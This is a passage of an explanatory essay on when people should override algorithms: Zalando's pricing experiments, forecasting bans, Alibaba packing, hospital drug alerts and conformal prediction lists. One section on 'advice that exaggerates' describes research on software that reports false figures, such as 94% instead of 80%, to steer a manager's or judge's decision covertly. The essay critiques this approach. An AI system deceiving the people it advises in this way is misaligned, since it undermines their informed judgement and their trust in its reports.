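During the period studied, overrides accounted for 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. Managers discount products that are already selling badly, so these shares do not show that overrides lose money.

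### Ranking the overrides

For each override, Zalando's tools predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the software's price. Huelden and colleagues ranked the overrides by the difference between the two margins.

Suppose Zalando pays €30 for a coat. The software proposes a price of €60, and the forecast predicts 10 sales and €300 of profit at that price. The manager proposes €45, and the forecast predicts 14 sales and €210 of profit. The override scores −€90 and ranks low.

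Now suppose a dress costs the firm €20. The software forecasts 10 sales and €300 of profit at its own price of €50, but 16 sales and €320 of profit at the manager's price of €40. The override scores +€20, the difference in forecast profit. The software may have been unable to choose €40 itself because a guardrail ruled out such a large price cut in one week.

### Blocking the lower-ranked half

Zalando first ran a pilot that blocked only overrides it expected to do badly. The pilot covered the lower-ranked half of overrides in 12 countries, on 32,897 products. Huelden and colleagues counted 124,923 articles, treating each combination of product and country as one article because prices can differ by country.

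The researchers sorted similar articles into 5,593 groups. For 15 days, Zalando discarded the category managers' proposals for a random half of the groups and kept the software's prices. The managers did not know about the experiment. The researchers randomised whole groups because randomising each article separately would have distorted the results. If Zalando blocks the discount on one pair of boots, customers may buy a similar pair that is still discounted, which makes the blocked override look more costly than it was.

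Blocking the overrides raised prices by about 36%. Sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, while profit rose by 237%. Huelden and colleagues give the price increase as 30%, but that figure treats a difference of 0.305 in the logarithm of the price as a percentage.

That last percentage is relative to the size of the profit or loss that the same articles would have made with the overrides in place. Blocking the overrides would turn a €1 profit into a €3.37 profit, or a €1 loss into a €1.37 profit.

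Huelden and colleagues do not publish amounts in euros or say which case applies. They report that, when they split the pilot's articles at the middle of the ranking, one part would have made a profit with the overrides and the other a loss. Their estimates imply that the profit or loss was about eight times as large in the lower-ranked part. If the lower-ranked part made the loss, as seems likely, the pilot's articles as a whole were losing money until Zalando blocked the overrides.

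In the pilot, the increase in profit per article was 58% smaller in the higher-ranked part than in the lower-ranked part, so the ranking separated less harmful overrides from more harmful ones.

Prices also varied more between countries once the managers' uniform discounts were gone. This supports the researchers' view that managers lost money partly by applying the same discount everywhere. However, the experiment did not separate that cause from others, such as discounts that were too large in every country.

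### Blocking every override

The main experiment lasted 13 days and covered Zalando's whole range in eight countries, with about 650,000 products and five million articles. Zalando blocked every override in randomly chosen groups, regardless of how well the override ranked. Managers had obtained approval for overrides on about 7% of the articles.

The table shows the effects of blocking in both experiments. An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

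| Articles | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: lower-ranked half of overrides | +36% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Main: all articles, overridden or not | −0.3% | −5.5% | −3.7%* | −3.6%* |
| Main: all overridden articles | +15% | −39% | −38% | −13%* |
| Main: lower-ranked half of overrides | +15% | −27% | −21% | +10.5%* |
| Main: higher-ranked half of overrides | +15% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

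Blocking all overrides did not raise profit, and the estimates suggest it may have reduced it. The clearest result is in the last row, where the 95% confidence interval for the fall in profit runs from about 10% to 54% (standard error 11 points). The higher-ranked overrides were therefore very probably making money. Blocking raised prices by almost the same percentage in both halves, so discount size alone does not explain why some overrides were better.

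Huelden and colleagues conclude that Zalando should block low-ranked overrides and allow the rest. The main experiment only weakly supports blocking the low-ranked ones. Its estimates imply that blocking just the lower-ranked half would have raised profit on overridden articles by about 5%, though the true effect could be zero. Overrides accounted for about 7% of Zalando's profit, so a 5% gain would have raised the company's profit by roughly 0.3%. Blocking the higher-ranked half would have reduced profit on overridden articles by about 18%.

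The pilot gives much stronger support for blocking, which is puzzling because both experiments set the cutoff at the middle of the ranking. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the main experiment had too little data on the lower-ranked half to detect a gain. But its 95% confidence interval, from a loss of 9% to a gain of 30%, is far below the pilot's 237%. A small starting profit may explain part of the difference, since it makes any change large in percentage terms. The pilot's overrides also seem to have been deeper discounts, because blocking them raised prices by 36%, compared with 15% in the main experiment. The experiments also ran in different countries, and fashion discounts change with the season. Another retailer should not expect a gain like the pilot's.

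### Two weeks in a fashion season

Both experiments were too short to show what happened to the clothes that stayed unsold. Suppose a coat cost Zalando €30 and a manager wants to discount it to €28. If Zalando blocks the discount and nobody buys the coat, blocking appears to have saved €2 in the two-week accounts. But if Zalando then has to clear the coat for €15 at the end of winter, it loses €15 instead of €2, so blocking has cost it €13.

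This matters because managers overrode partly to clear excess stock, and blocking reduced sales so much. Some of the coats would have sold later at a good price, so the experiments' results could be too high or too low. Gouttes says the pricing system is meant to maximise profit over the whole year. To judge a filter by that standard, Zalando would have to follow the same articles until the end of the season.

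Blocking overrides can also change the prices of other products. In the main experiment, the average price across all products fell very slightly, even though blocking raised the prices of the overridden ones. Huelden and colleagues believe the algorithm offset the higher prices by discounting other products more. A retailer with a fixed revenue target would therefore misjudge a filter if it looked only at the products whose overrides the filter had blocked.

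### A ban on small adjustments

A company could use a simpler filter that refuses every adjustment below a certain size, without having to predict which overrides will do well. Fildes and colleagues found that planners' large adjustments tend to be more useful than their small ones, which is the reason for trying it. *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011) tested the filter with 130 business students in Sydney and found that it made their forecasts worse.

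Each student forecast monthly demand for a product over 41 months. Software supplied a statistical forecast that did not account for sales promotions. In nine months, the student received a message announcing a promotion and describing how much past promotions had raised sales, which gave good reason to increase the forecast. In seven other months, the message contained only rumours, such as a sales manager's gut feeling. In the remaining 25 months, there was no reason to change the forecast.

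One group of students could adjust the forecast freely. In another group, the software rejected small adjustments, with an explanation that it allowed changes only for major factors missing from the statistical forecast. Students could then try a larger change or accept the forecast. The researchers set the minimum adjustment at 31 units for products with steady demand and 51 for products with erratic demand. Nearly all past promotions had raised sales by more than these minimums, so students could still make almost every adjustment they needed.

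The next table shows how often each group ended up changing the forecast and how large the errors were. The frequencies are calculated from the rates that Goodwin and colleagues report. Errors are percentages of underlying demand, before random variation.

| Type of month | Forecasts changed, free | Forecasts changed, with ban | Error, free | Error, with ban | Error of the unadjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
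| No news | 21% | 15% | 22.9% | 24.7% | 19.6% |
| Rumour | 51% | 39% | 26.3% | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| Promotion | 76% | 61% | 22.7% | 28.9% | 30.2% |

The ban reduced needless adjustments, but it also discouraged students from adjusting for promotions. They tried to change 65% of promotion forecasts with the ban and 76% without it. This drop occurred mostly before the software had refused any changes that month. Perhaps the students had concluded from a few earlier refusals that changes were unwelcome.

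The students who persisted often made their adjustments larger. After a refusal, they did so in 35% of cases in months without news, 67% in rumour months and 71% in promotion months. In promotion months, larger adjustments usually helped because the right adjustment was large. In months without news, 93% of the enlarged adjustments made the forecast worse. The average adjustment was 31% of the forecast with the ban and 23% without it.

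The strawberry shop shows why a few enlarged overrides can undo the benefit of the ban. When a manager has no private information, raising an order from 40 punnets to 45 costs £1.25 a day on average, and raising it to 50 costs £5. If head office forbids changes of fewer than 10 punnets and more than one manager in four responds by adding 10 instead of 5, the ban costs more than it saves. At the 35% rate that Goodwin and colleagues observed in months without news, the average loss would rise from £1.25 to about £1.77.

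The evidence against the ban has limits. The students received no money for accuracy, though they knew about the promotions and saw their results at the end. The ban also had a much smaller effect when Goodwin and colleagues compared the forecasts with actual demand, which includes random variation. The average error was then 25.4% with the ban and 25.1% without it. The students' attempts to get round the rule are more informative, because a planner whose job depends on looking useful has at least as much reason to try.

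A third group could adjust freely but received a warning when a change seemed unwise, or a suggestion to reconsider if they left a promotion month unadjusted. They ignored the warning more than three-quarters of the time, and their forecasts were no more accurate overall than those of students who received no advice. Although they were free to ignore the advice, they rated the system less acceptable to companies (2.85 on a five-point scale) than students under the ban did (3.35). People may dislike repeated prompts to reconsider more than a fixed rule.

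The 2011 paper describes an earlier experiment by Goodwin in which a milder obstacle worked better. Forecasters who had to give a reason for each adjustment made fewer unnecessary adjustments and just as many useful ones. Even requiring forecasters to say whether they wanted to make an adjustment reduced the unnecessary ones.

### Limits on number and limits on size

The vending workers faced a limit on the number of overrides and the students a minimum size for each one, which may explain much of the difference in results. A worker allowed two reductions per machine has to compare products and give up the least useful changes, and can't get another change by making one bigger. A student under the ban had no fixed number of adjustments to ration, and could get any adjustment accepted by enlarging it.

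The vending limit also restricted reductions in stock, which is where the workers tended to go wrong. Free overrides lowered both stock and sales, so the workers seem to have cut some products that would have sold.

A company that limits the number of overrides must also decide whether the limit applies to each machine or to the whole round. Suppose a worker visits ten machines and may make two reductions at each. If one machine is in an office closed for a holiday, the worker can still reduce only two of its products. A limit of 20 for the whole round would let the worker make more reductions at that machine and fewer elsewhere, but it would also let a worker who dislikes carrying heavy crates use all 20 on bottled water.

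### Who should rank the overrides?

At the vending company, the workers ranked their own overrides, so they could use facts the software lacked. This approach works only if workers want the same result as the company and know which of their changes are most valuable. The larger gains among experienced workers suggest that some workers are better at this than others.

A Zalando manager with 39,000 products cannot rank every proposed discount in every country, but the forecast can score them all within the normal weekly process. Huelden and colleagues point out that the score needs no further engineering because it comes from tools Zalando already used.

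However, the software can rank an override only on the information it has. Suppose the strawberry chain scores each order by its predicted profit. If the manager raises the order from 40 punnets to 60, the change scores −£20 whether or not there is a school fair, because the forecast does not include the fair. A filter that blocks negative scores would stop the manager from raising the order just to fill the shelves, but it would also block the increase for the fair, which was worth £60.

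The theoretical paper *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) notes that human adjustments can also help when the forecast is deficient. But a filter based on the same forecast is then likely to reject those adjustments. For example, if Allegheny County had used its faulty risk scores to rank overrides, it might have blocked the corrections that hotline staff were making.

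Huelden and colleagues think the ranking worked at Zalando because of the guardrails. The software sometimes predicts that a deep discount would be profitable, but the guardrails block it because such predictions are considered too uncertain. If a manager independently proposes the same discount, the company has two reasons to believe in it and can go past the guardrail with more confidence.

This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not test it. Zalando could check how many of the high-ranked overrides broke a guardrail, and whether those overrides earned more than the others. If they did, the ranking would mainly be finding cases where the guardrails were too strict. It would still miss overrides based on a manager's knowledge of a new trend if the forecast predicted no benefit from the discount.

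One way to find such cases is to let a few low-ranked overrides through at random. Suppose the strawberry chain lets through one in ten of those its filter would block. If these overrides lose £20 each, the test costs an average of £2 per override the filter would block. But if a school near one shop starts holding a fair every Thursday, the chain will eventually notice that the Thursday overrides make money. Without the test, the extra demand would never appear in the sales data.

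### Once people know about the filter

Zalando's pilot measured the effect of secretly discarding some of the discounts that managers proposed in the usual way. A permanent filter could not stay secret for long, because managers would see that their prices had not changed. They might then change their behaviour, as the students did.

Limiting overrides might change how managers behave, and some of those changes would be useful. If managers see the predicted profit before submitting a discount, they might drop a bad proposal or reduce the discount. But they might stop looking for good proposals if they learn that the company blocks half of all proposals, since having less authority can reduce their effort.

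The type of cutoff a filter uses also affects how easily people can get round it. Suppose a manager has ten proposals and the filter blocks the lower-ranked half of each manager's list. The manager can get all ten through by adding ten absurd discounts that are certain to rank last, which do no harm because the filter blocks them. A fixed minimum score, such as a predicted loss of no more than €10, prevents this, but it doesn't limit how many qualifying overrides take effect.

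A company could measure these reactions by applying the filter to all its category managers but telling only a random half about it. If the managers who knew proposed fewer good discounts, or more extreme ones, the company could subtract that loss from the filter's apparent gain. The experiment would need to last longer than two weeks, since the students in Goodwin and colleagues' study gradually learned to avoid refusals but showed little sign of learning to forecast better.

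## When should a system change or withhold its advice?

A firm can let people override any recommendation and still improve results by choosing its advice based on how they are likely to respond. Suppose the strawberry chain's software finds a plan to order a large batch on Thursday and advertise it on Friday. The plan adds £100 to profit if the manager takes both steps, and nothing if they miss either. A manager who follows each piece of advice 60% of the time takes both steps 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so the plan is worth £36 on average. If a simpler plan adds £50 whether or not the manager follows every step, the software should recommend that one.

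The two-step plan becomes the better advice once adherence exceeds about 71%, because 0.71² is just over one half. The better advice also depends on how the manager misses steps. If they decide on Thursday whether to follow the whole plan, and follow it 60% of the time, the plan is worth £60 and is again the better advice.

### When people may ignore the next step

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, give a general version of this argument. They consider a series of decisions in which each action affects the situation the person faces next. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. If the person follows the software with probability q at each step, and otherwise does what they have always done, the policy that takes effect is

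effective policy = q × recommended policy + (1 − q) × usual policy

Conventional software recommends the policy that would be best if people always followed its advice (q = 1). Grand-Clément and Pauphilet instead choose the recommendations that produce the best effective policy, meaning what people actually do. Their method values each situation on the assumption that the person will sometimes ignore later advice, then picks the best current recommendation. Standard algorithms can do the calculation.

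Advice that ignores q, the probability that the person follows it, can be worse than no advice. For example, software might recommend a new treatment that works well with the right follow-up, but the doctor might then choose the wrong follow-up out of habit. In one of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's examples, such advice beats existing practice only if the person follows it more than 95% of the time. Advice designed for the correct q never does worse than existing practice, because the software can always recommend existing practice.

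That example was built to show how large the losses can get, and they were smaller in a simulation of a machine that wears out in stages. With full adherence, the best policy is to leave the machine alone in its first four conditions and repair it from the fifth. If the operator normally never repairs the machine, recommending this policy loses up to 13.34% of the return that better-chosen advice would achieve, although nothing is lost when adherence is at least 88%. If the operator already repairs the machine once it has broken down, the loss is at most about 4%. A firm rarely knows the adherence level exactly, so Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest testing an algorithm at several levels before using it.

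Partial adherence does not change the best advice when one decision does not affect the next. The strawberry shop throws away its leftovers every evening, so today's order does not affect tomorrow's decision. If the manager ignores the software on two days in five, the shop earns less, but the software should still recommend 40 punnets.

This holds only if the manager is equally likely to follow any recommendation. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a more flexible model, in which P(a | r, x) is the probability that a person takes action a after receiving recommendation r in situation x. For example, a driver might follow advice to slow down a little but ignore advice to brake hard. The software then has to compare recommendations by the actions they are likely to cause, even for a single decision.

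### Larger boxes at Alibaba

A large field test of this idea took place in Alibaba's warehouses, where software tells packing workers which box to use and how to arrange the items in it to waste as little space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that workers departed from the software's instructions for 5.8% of packages.

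Switching from the box the software proposes takes time, and the researchers distinguish two reasons why workers do it. In an "information deviation", the worker has found a better solution. For instance, the software had no data on which items fold or compress, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box. In a "complexity deviation", the worker cannot or does not want to carry out a difficult arrangement exactly, and often takes a larger box instead.

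Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and the new software prescribed a larger box for those packages from the start. It did not adjust for information deviations, which makes sense because a worker who folds a coat into a smaller box saves the company money.

The trial ran for two weeks in 2018 and covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to a summary by Van Mieghem, one of the researchers. Each order was randomly assigned to the old or the new software. Among the packages the model picked out, workers switched to a larger box 29.5% of the time with the old software and 23.8% with the new. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%.

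The time saved is better evidence that the new software helped than the fall in switching, since the software now recommended the larger boxes that many workers would have chosen anyway. If all the time saved came from avoided switches, each one would have saved about 79% of the average packing time for such a package (4.5 ÷ 5.7). That seems a lot, so the larger boxes probably also sped up packing for workers who would have used the smaller ones.

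The drawback is extra cardboard. Many of the packages the model picked out did not need a larger box, since workers using the old software had not switched to one for about seven in ten of them. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) reports that the savings from fewer delays exceed the added cost of materials, and that the algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year. A better prediction model would save more because it would enlarge fewer boxes unnecessarily.

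### Recommendations that are costly to reject

Sometimes a system should give no advice. A recommendation gives a person information, but it can also make it riskier for them personally to choose a different option. A judge who releases a defendant against the software's advice may be criticised if the defendant commits a crime, while a judge who followed the same advice could blame the software.

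*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models decision-makers who face an extra penalty for mistakes that go against a recommendation. Suppose that detaining a defendant who would have behaved well does 1 unit of harm, and releasing one who then commits misconduct does 3. A judge who cares only about these harms should release anyone whose probability of misconduct is at most 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. If the software recommends detention, suppose a mistaken release also brings the judge bad publicity, which the judge counts as another 3 units of harm. The judge then releases the defendant only if the probability is at most 1/(1 + 3 + 3), or about 14%.

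The judge therefore keeps defendants between 14% and 25% in jail, despite believing that releasing them would do less harm. The judge has noticed the system's error but is afraid to correct it, whereas automation bias makes people miss such errors.

One remedy is for the software to recommend detention less often. Another is for it to make no recommendation when its estimate is uncertain. The judge can then infer that the case is close and, because the penalty no longer applies, can act on what they have learned in court. However, the judge no longer sees the software's exact estimate, which might have been useful. McLaughlin and Spiess find that withholding a recommendation is most likely to help when the estimate doesn't clearly favour either decision.

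### Advice aimed at likely mistakes

Even when people can reject advice without penalty, the most accurate prediction may not be the most useful recommendation. Suppose 60 of every 100 applicants of a certain type are good. Software that decides alone should hire them all. But suppose recruiters make the final decision, and 50 of the 100 are engineers, all of them good, whom the recruiters hire whatever the software recommends. The recruiters follow its advice on the other 50, of whom only 10 are good. Recommending that they hire this type leads the firm to take on 40 bad applicants, while recommending rejection makes it miss only 10 good ones, because the recruiters still hire the engineers.

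McLaughlin and Spiess derive from this the general rule that software should evaluate a recommendation only by the decisions it would change. They tested the rule in an online experiment with 1,083 people, who each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions and earned a $2 bonus if a randomly picked decision was correct. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. The software had only each applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. Perfect use of either piece of information alone would give 76% correct decisions.

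One version of the software recommended whatever was most often right for each personality type. A "complementary" version ignored the engineers and recommended what was most often right for everyone else, which changed its advice on type E from hire to reject. Two other versions gave no advice on types B and C.

| Advice | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Advice overridden | Correct decisions |
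|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire | 19.7% | 76.2% |
| Predictive, with silence | Reject | – | Hire | Hire | 23.5% | 78.8% |
| Complementary | Reject | Hire | Hire | Reject | 25.6% | 81.6% |
| Complementary, with silence | Reject | – | Hire | Reject | 28.2% | 80.1% |

With the predictive advice, people performed as well as the software could have alone. With the complementary advice, they did about five points better, even though they overrode it more often. A firm that chose the advice people followed more often would therefore have picked the less effective kind.

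The case for withholding advice is weaker. Doing so improved results with the predictive advice by 2.6 points but did not help people who received the complementary advice. In theory, the last version in the table was the best, since a perfectly rational person using it would have made only one mistake in 25 decisions, but McLaughlin and Spiess suspect it was too complicated.

The designers of this experiment also had the unusual advantage of knowing in advance which applicants people would judge correctly. A firm would first have to record what its staff decide without advice, then train the software on their mistakes. This works if people are more willing to take advice on decisions they would otherwise get wrong. The store managers who followed their ordering software least where it was most precise did not behave like that. A firm that doubts the assumption can vary the advice at random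 and see which decisions change.

Software can also learn when to withhold advice. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) tested a learned policy for doing this on people classifying images and emails. The policy helped more when people followed the advice it showed.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have been dealing with too much advice from software for years. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn that it interacts with another drug or that the patient has a recorded allergy. Doctors can usually override the alert, though hospitals make a few impossible to bypass.

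Doctors often dismiss the alerts they see when entering orders on a computer. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates of 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Doctors at some hospitals were therefore ignoring mostly useless alerts, while those at others were also ignoring many that mattered.

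Frequent false alarms can make doctors dismiss alerts out of habit and overlook the true ones too, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. But an override does not always mean that the doctor ignored the warning. At a Saudi hospital that Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. If they did so, more than half of these overrides followed the advice. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* similarly points out that doctors may dismiss an alert and later order a heart scan because of it.

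A hospital that suppresses alerts has to weigh the useful warnings it loses against the extra attention doctors give the rest. Suppose software shows 100 alerts a day, of which 10 matter, and doctors act on half of those 10. The hospital then cuts the total to 30 and loses one alert that mattered. The change is worthwhile only if doctors now act on more than five of the remaining nine that matter, or about 56%. If they act on 80%, the alerts prevent about seven problems a day instead of five.

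The best evidence that fewer alerts can work comes from nine Dutch intensive care units (ICUs). A team led by Amsterdam UMC, a university hospital, adapted the alert software to show only drug interactions that are high-risk for ICU patients. The units switched at different times, in random order, and the study included 9,887 patients. After adjustment for differences between patients and units, doctors gave 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations (95% confidence interval 5–18%). Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU* reports that staff also monitored patients better when they could not avoid such a combination, and that patients spent less time in the ICU.

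However, only five of the nine units used interaction alerts before the trial. The change removed alerts in those five units and introduced them in the other four. The 12% is an average over both groups, so it shows that a short list of relevant alerts is better than what these units had before, but it does not measure the benefit of suppression alone.

There is less evidence from elsewhere. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, found that ranking alerts by severity, or using machine learning to suppress them, had proved feasible only in single-site studies. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, whose searches ran to the end of 2024, describes the effect of interaction alerts on patients as unproven. If the alerts do little for patients, removing some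 is unlikely to do much harm, but it may do little good beyond saving doctors' time.

In *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025), the American Medical Informatics Association nevertheless advises hospitals to show interaction alerts only for severe risks. Severity alone may be too crude a test. In a study by Edrees and colleagues, doctors overrode 87.3% of even the most severe interaction alerts, and more than half of the alerts were about combining a single anti-nausea drug with others that affect heart rhythm. The Dutch team chose its alerts for a particular kind of patient. Systems could also check whether the patient has already taken the drug safely, which would remove many false allergy alerts.

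### Advice that exaggerates

A system could also exaggerate its advice, because people often move only part of the way towards a recommendation. In a pension experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found that participants' final portfolios differed about 28–40% as much as the AI recommendations did.

Suppose the strawberry manager wants to order 60 punnets and moves 40% of the way towards whatever the software recommends. A recommendation of 40 produces an order of 52. To get an order of 40, the software would have to recommend 10. Recommending 10 instead of 40 would also lower the order by an extra 12 punnets on the day of the school fair, when the manager is right to want more.

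Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, study how far software could steer people's decisions by changing its advice. In one of their examples, a loan manager underestimates high probabilities. The software calculates that an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, but the manager would treat this as 67%. If the software reports 94% instead, the manager treats it as 80% and makes the decision the firm wants. The software can often learn how a person responds from their past decisions, even if all its earlier advice was truthful.

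This approach can be criticised as covert control. The loan manager still signs and answers for every decision, but the firm has in effect made it by giving them a false number. Xu and Dean describe their approach as a "soft" way to implement the algorithm's decision. In another of their examples, a judge is more lenient to women than to men, so the software reports 0.27 for a woman and 0.64 for a man to get the same decision of 0.4 for both. This corrects the judge's bias by giving two similar defendants different scores because of their sex, without the defendants or the judge knowing.

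The method also requires that the software can identify the right decision and that the person has no information the software lacks. If the loan manager has just heard that the applicant is about to lose their job, the software's unaltered estimate of 80% is too high, and the reported 94% is even further off.

Steering people becomes much harder once they suspect it. Suppose the software can predict tomorrow's demand exactly and is designed to make the order match it. The manager knows only that demand lies between 10 and 60 punnets, and wants to order 5 more than customers will buy. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the order and its target. If the manager believed every figure, the software would report 5 less than the true demand. A manager who realised this would add 5 back, and the software would then subtract 10. This could continue indefinitely, so no exact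 figure is believable.

Xu and Dean prove that in such a situation the software can credibly report only ranges. Here it can report whether demand is below or above 45. On hearing "below", the manager orders 32.5 on average, and on hearing "above", 57.5. When demand is exactly 45, both orders miss it by 12.5, so the software never gains by sending the wrong message. If the manager wanted 12.5 or more extra punnets, even this report would not be credible, and the manager would learn nothing.

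If the firm gave honest figures and the manager trusted them, every order would be 5 too high and the firm's loss would be 25. With only two believable messages, its average loss is about 102. So a firm that shades its figures to correct a small bias could lose much more if its staff find out. Staff may also have other ways to check, and an exaggerated figure is easier to spot next to an honest one. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) considers people who combine a firm's advice with an answer from another AI.

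Some of the designs in this section don't need secrecy. A worker at Alibaba can see that a box is large, and a hospital can publish the list of alerts it has switched off. In the hiring experiment, participants could look up which personality types the software recommended, and the complementary advice still worked best. They were paid for correct decisions, so they wanted the same result as the designers and had no reason to distrust advice aimed at their mistakes.

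## Does it help to narrow the choices a person is offered?

A system can offer a short list of decisions and require the person to choose from it, instead of recommending just one. The strawberry manager might have to choose between orders of 35, 40 and 45 punnets. This resembles the range of acceptable decisions in the theory of delegation, except that the software draws up a new list for each case. The list also takes effect earlier than Zalando's filter. A manager who can only pick from the list never proposes 60 punnets, so head office does not find out that they wanted to order that many.

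Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, proposed forced choice, in which people must choose from a list of options. They intended it to let people use what they know without having to judge when to trust a single recommendation.

### Building the list

The 2022 proposal was for classification, which means assigning a case to one of several categories, such as naming the object in a photograph. A classifier is software that gives each category a score between 0 and 1, and a prediction set is a list of the categories that might be right. Conformal prediction is a method of setting the cut-off so that the list contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works like this:

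1. Take, say, 99 photographs that played no part in training the classifier and whose right answers are known.
2. For each one, record the score that the classifier gives to the right answer.
3. Sort the 99 scores from highest to lowest and use the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.15.
4. For a new photograph, list every category that scores at least 0.15.

If the new photograph comes from the same source as the others, its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places, which would put it on the list.

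The list gets longer as the classifier's confidence falls. For example, a clear picture of a dog that scores 0.97 for "dog" gets a list with one entry, while a blurred one that scores 0.45 for "dog", 0.30 for "cat" and 0.20 for "bear" gets a list with all three.

The 90% is an average. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn that people sometimes misread it as applying to the case in front of them. If most photographs are clear, the lists could include the right answer for 99% of the clear ones and only 60% of the blurred ones and still meet the target.

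The designer also has to choose a target for how often the list should contain the right answer. Raising the target makes the lists longer and the choice harder, while lowering it means more lists omit the right answer, and anyone who must choose from one of those will be wrong.

### Sixteen kinds of object

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested forced choice on 2,751 people recruited online, who made 194,407 judgements about 1,200 distorted photographs. Each photograph belonged to one of 16 categories, such as chair, bear or truck. People choosing from all 16 were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%. If the lists people chose from contained the right answer in 95% of cases, they would have to pick it in about 89% of those cases to match the classifier.

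Some participants had to choose a category from the list, while others could also click "Other" and name any category. Those restricted to the list were more accurate across the whole range of competitive settings.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this by noting that people who had the "Other" button found the right answer off the list less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was on it. This comparison is imperfect because some of the wrong answers were themselves on the list, and removing the button would not have prevented those. The relevant test is whether leaving the list corrects more answers than it makes wrong. The direct comparison of accuracy is better evidence, and it favours forced choice.

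The researchers also found a quick way to look for the best target. They assumed that someone who picks the right answer from a list of six would also have picked it from a list of three that still contained it. One answer therefore gives information about many settings, and about seven answers are enough to learn something about all 120 possible settings. Nobody can check this assumption for an individual, because a person can see a photograph for the first time only once. But on the harder photographs, people were more accurate on average when the list was shorter, provided it contained the right answer, as the assumption implies.

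### Lists that people may leave

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 450 people identified objects in photographs, emotions in Reddit comments or types of name in Wikipedia sentences. A third had no help, a third saw a model's top three answers, and a third saw conformal lists, which varied in length but contained the right answer about as often as the top-three lists. People who saw a list could always choose an answer that was not on it.

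In all three tasks, people did better with the conformal lists than with the fixed lists of three. The conformal lists were also shorter on average, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of fewer options from the benefit of seeing the model's uncertainty.

In two of the three tasks, however, the model alone was more accurate than the people using it. In the emotions task, people with conformal lists were right 59.1% of the time, while the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time. These participants already chose from the list in 92% of cases. Requiring them to do so would have changed only the other 8% of answers, unless it also affected how they chose within the list. Even if all of those answers had become correct, the participants would only have matched the model. So people with a compulsory list can beat the model only if they are good at choosing among its leading candidates.

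### Right answers that the list leaves out

The list of options that helps a person choose most accurately does not always include the most likely answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an example, restated here in terms of diseases. A patient has disease A with probability 40%, B with probability 35% and C with probability 25%. The doctor never confuses B with C, but mistakes either of them for A 40% of the time. If the patient has A, the doctor is equally likely to name any of the three.

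With all three diseases on the list, the doctor is right 49% of the time. If the list has only B and C, this rises to 60%, because the doctor can always tell those two apart. Conformal prediction cannot produce that list, since it adds answers in order of their scores and A comes first. De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best list is in general computationally intractable, but they give a simple procedure that, by its own estimate of accuracy, never does worse than conformal prediction.

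The doctor with the two-disease list misdiagnoses every patient who has A. Without the list, the same doctor would have correctly diagnosed a third of them, or 13% of all patients. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm, meaning that the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. The list still raises accuracy because it helps a different 24% of patients.

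An organisation can estimate this harm before it introduces the lists. If, as before, shortening a list never makes a person miss an answer that is still on it, a list does harm only when it omits the right answer and the person would have been right unaided. To find out how often that happens, the organisation can have staff decide some cases without help and work out which lists the system would have shown them. Under the rule that Straitouri and colleagues derive, an organisation that has 199 such cases and wants an expected rate of harm of 5% or less should use the shortest lists that omit the right answer in at most nine of the cases that staff got right.

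This method detected some harm in the distorted-photograph data at every setting that removed options, and the most accurate settings exceeded a 1% cap on average harm. The method also counts all mistakes as equally bad, and a cap on the average does not stop the harm from falling mainly on one group of people.

When some mistakes are much worse than others, the person should take account of what the list omits. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, consider someone who sees a list of possible conditions and then chooses an action. If α is the highest probability that the list omits the truth, the worst expected loss from an action is

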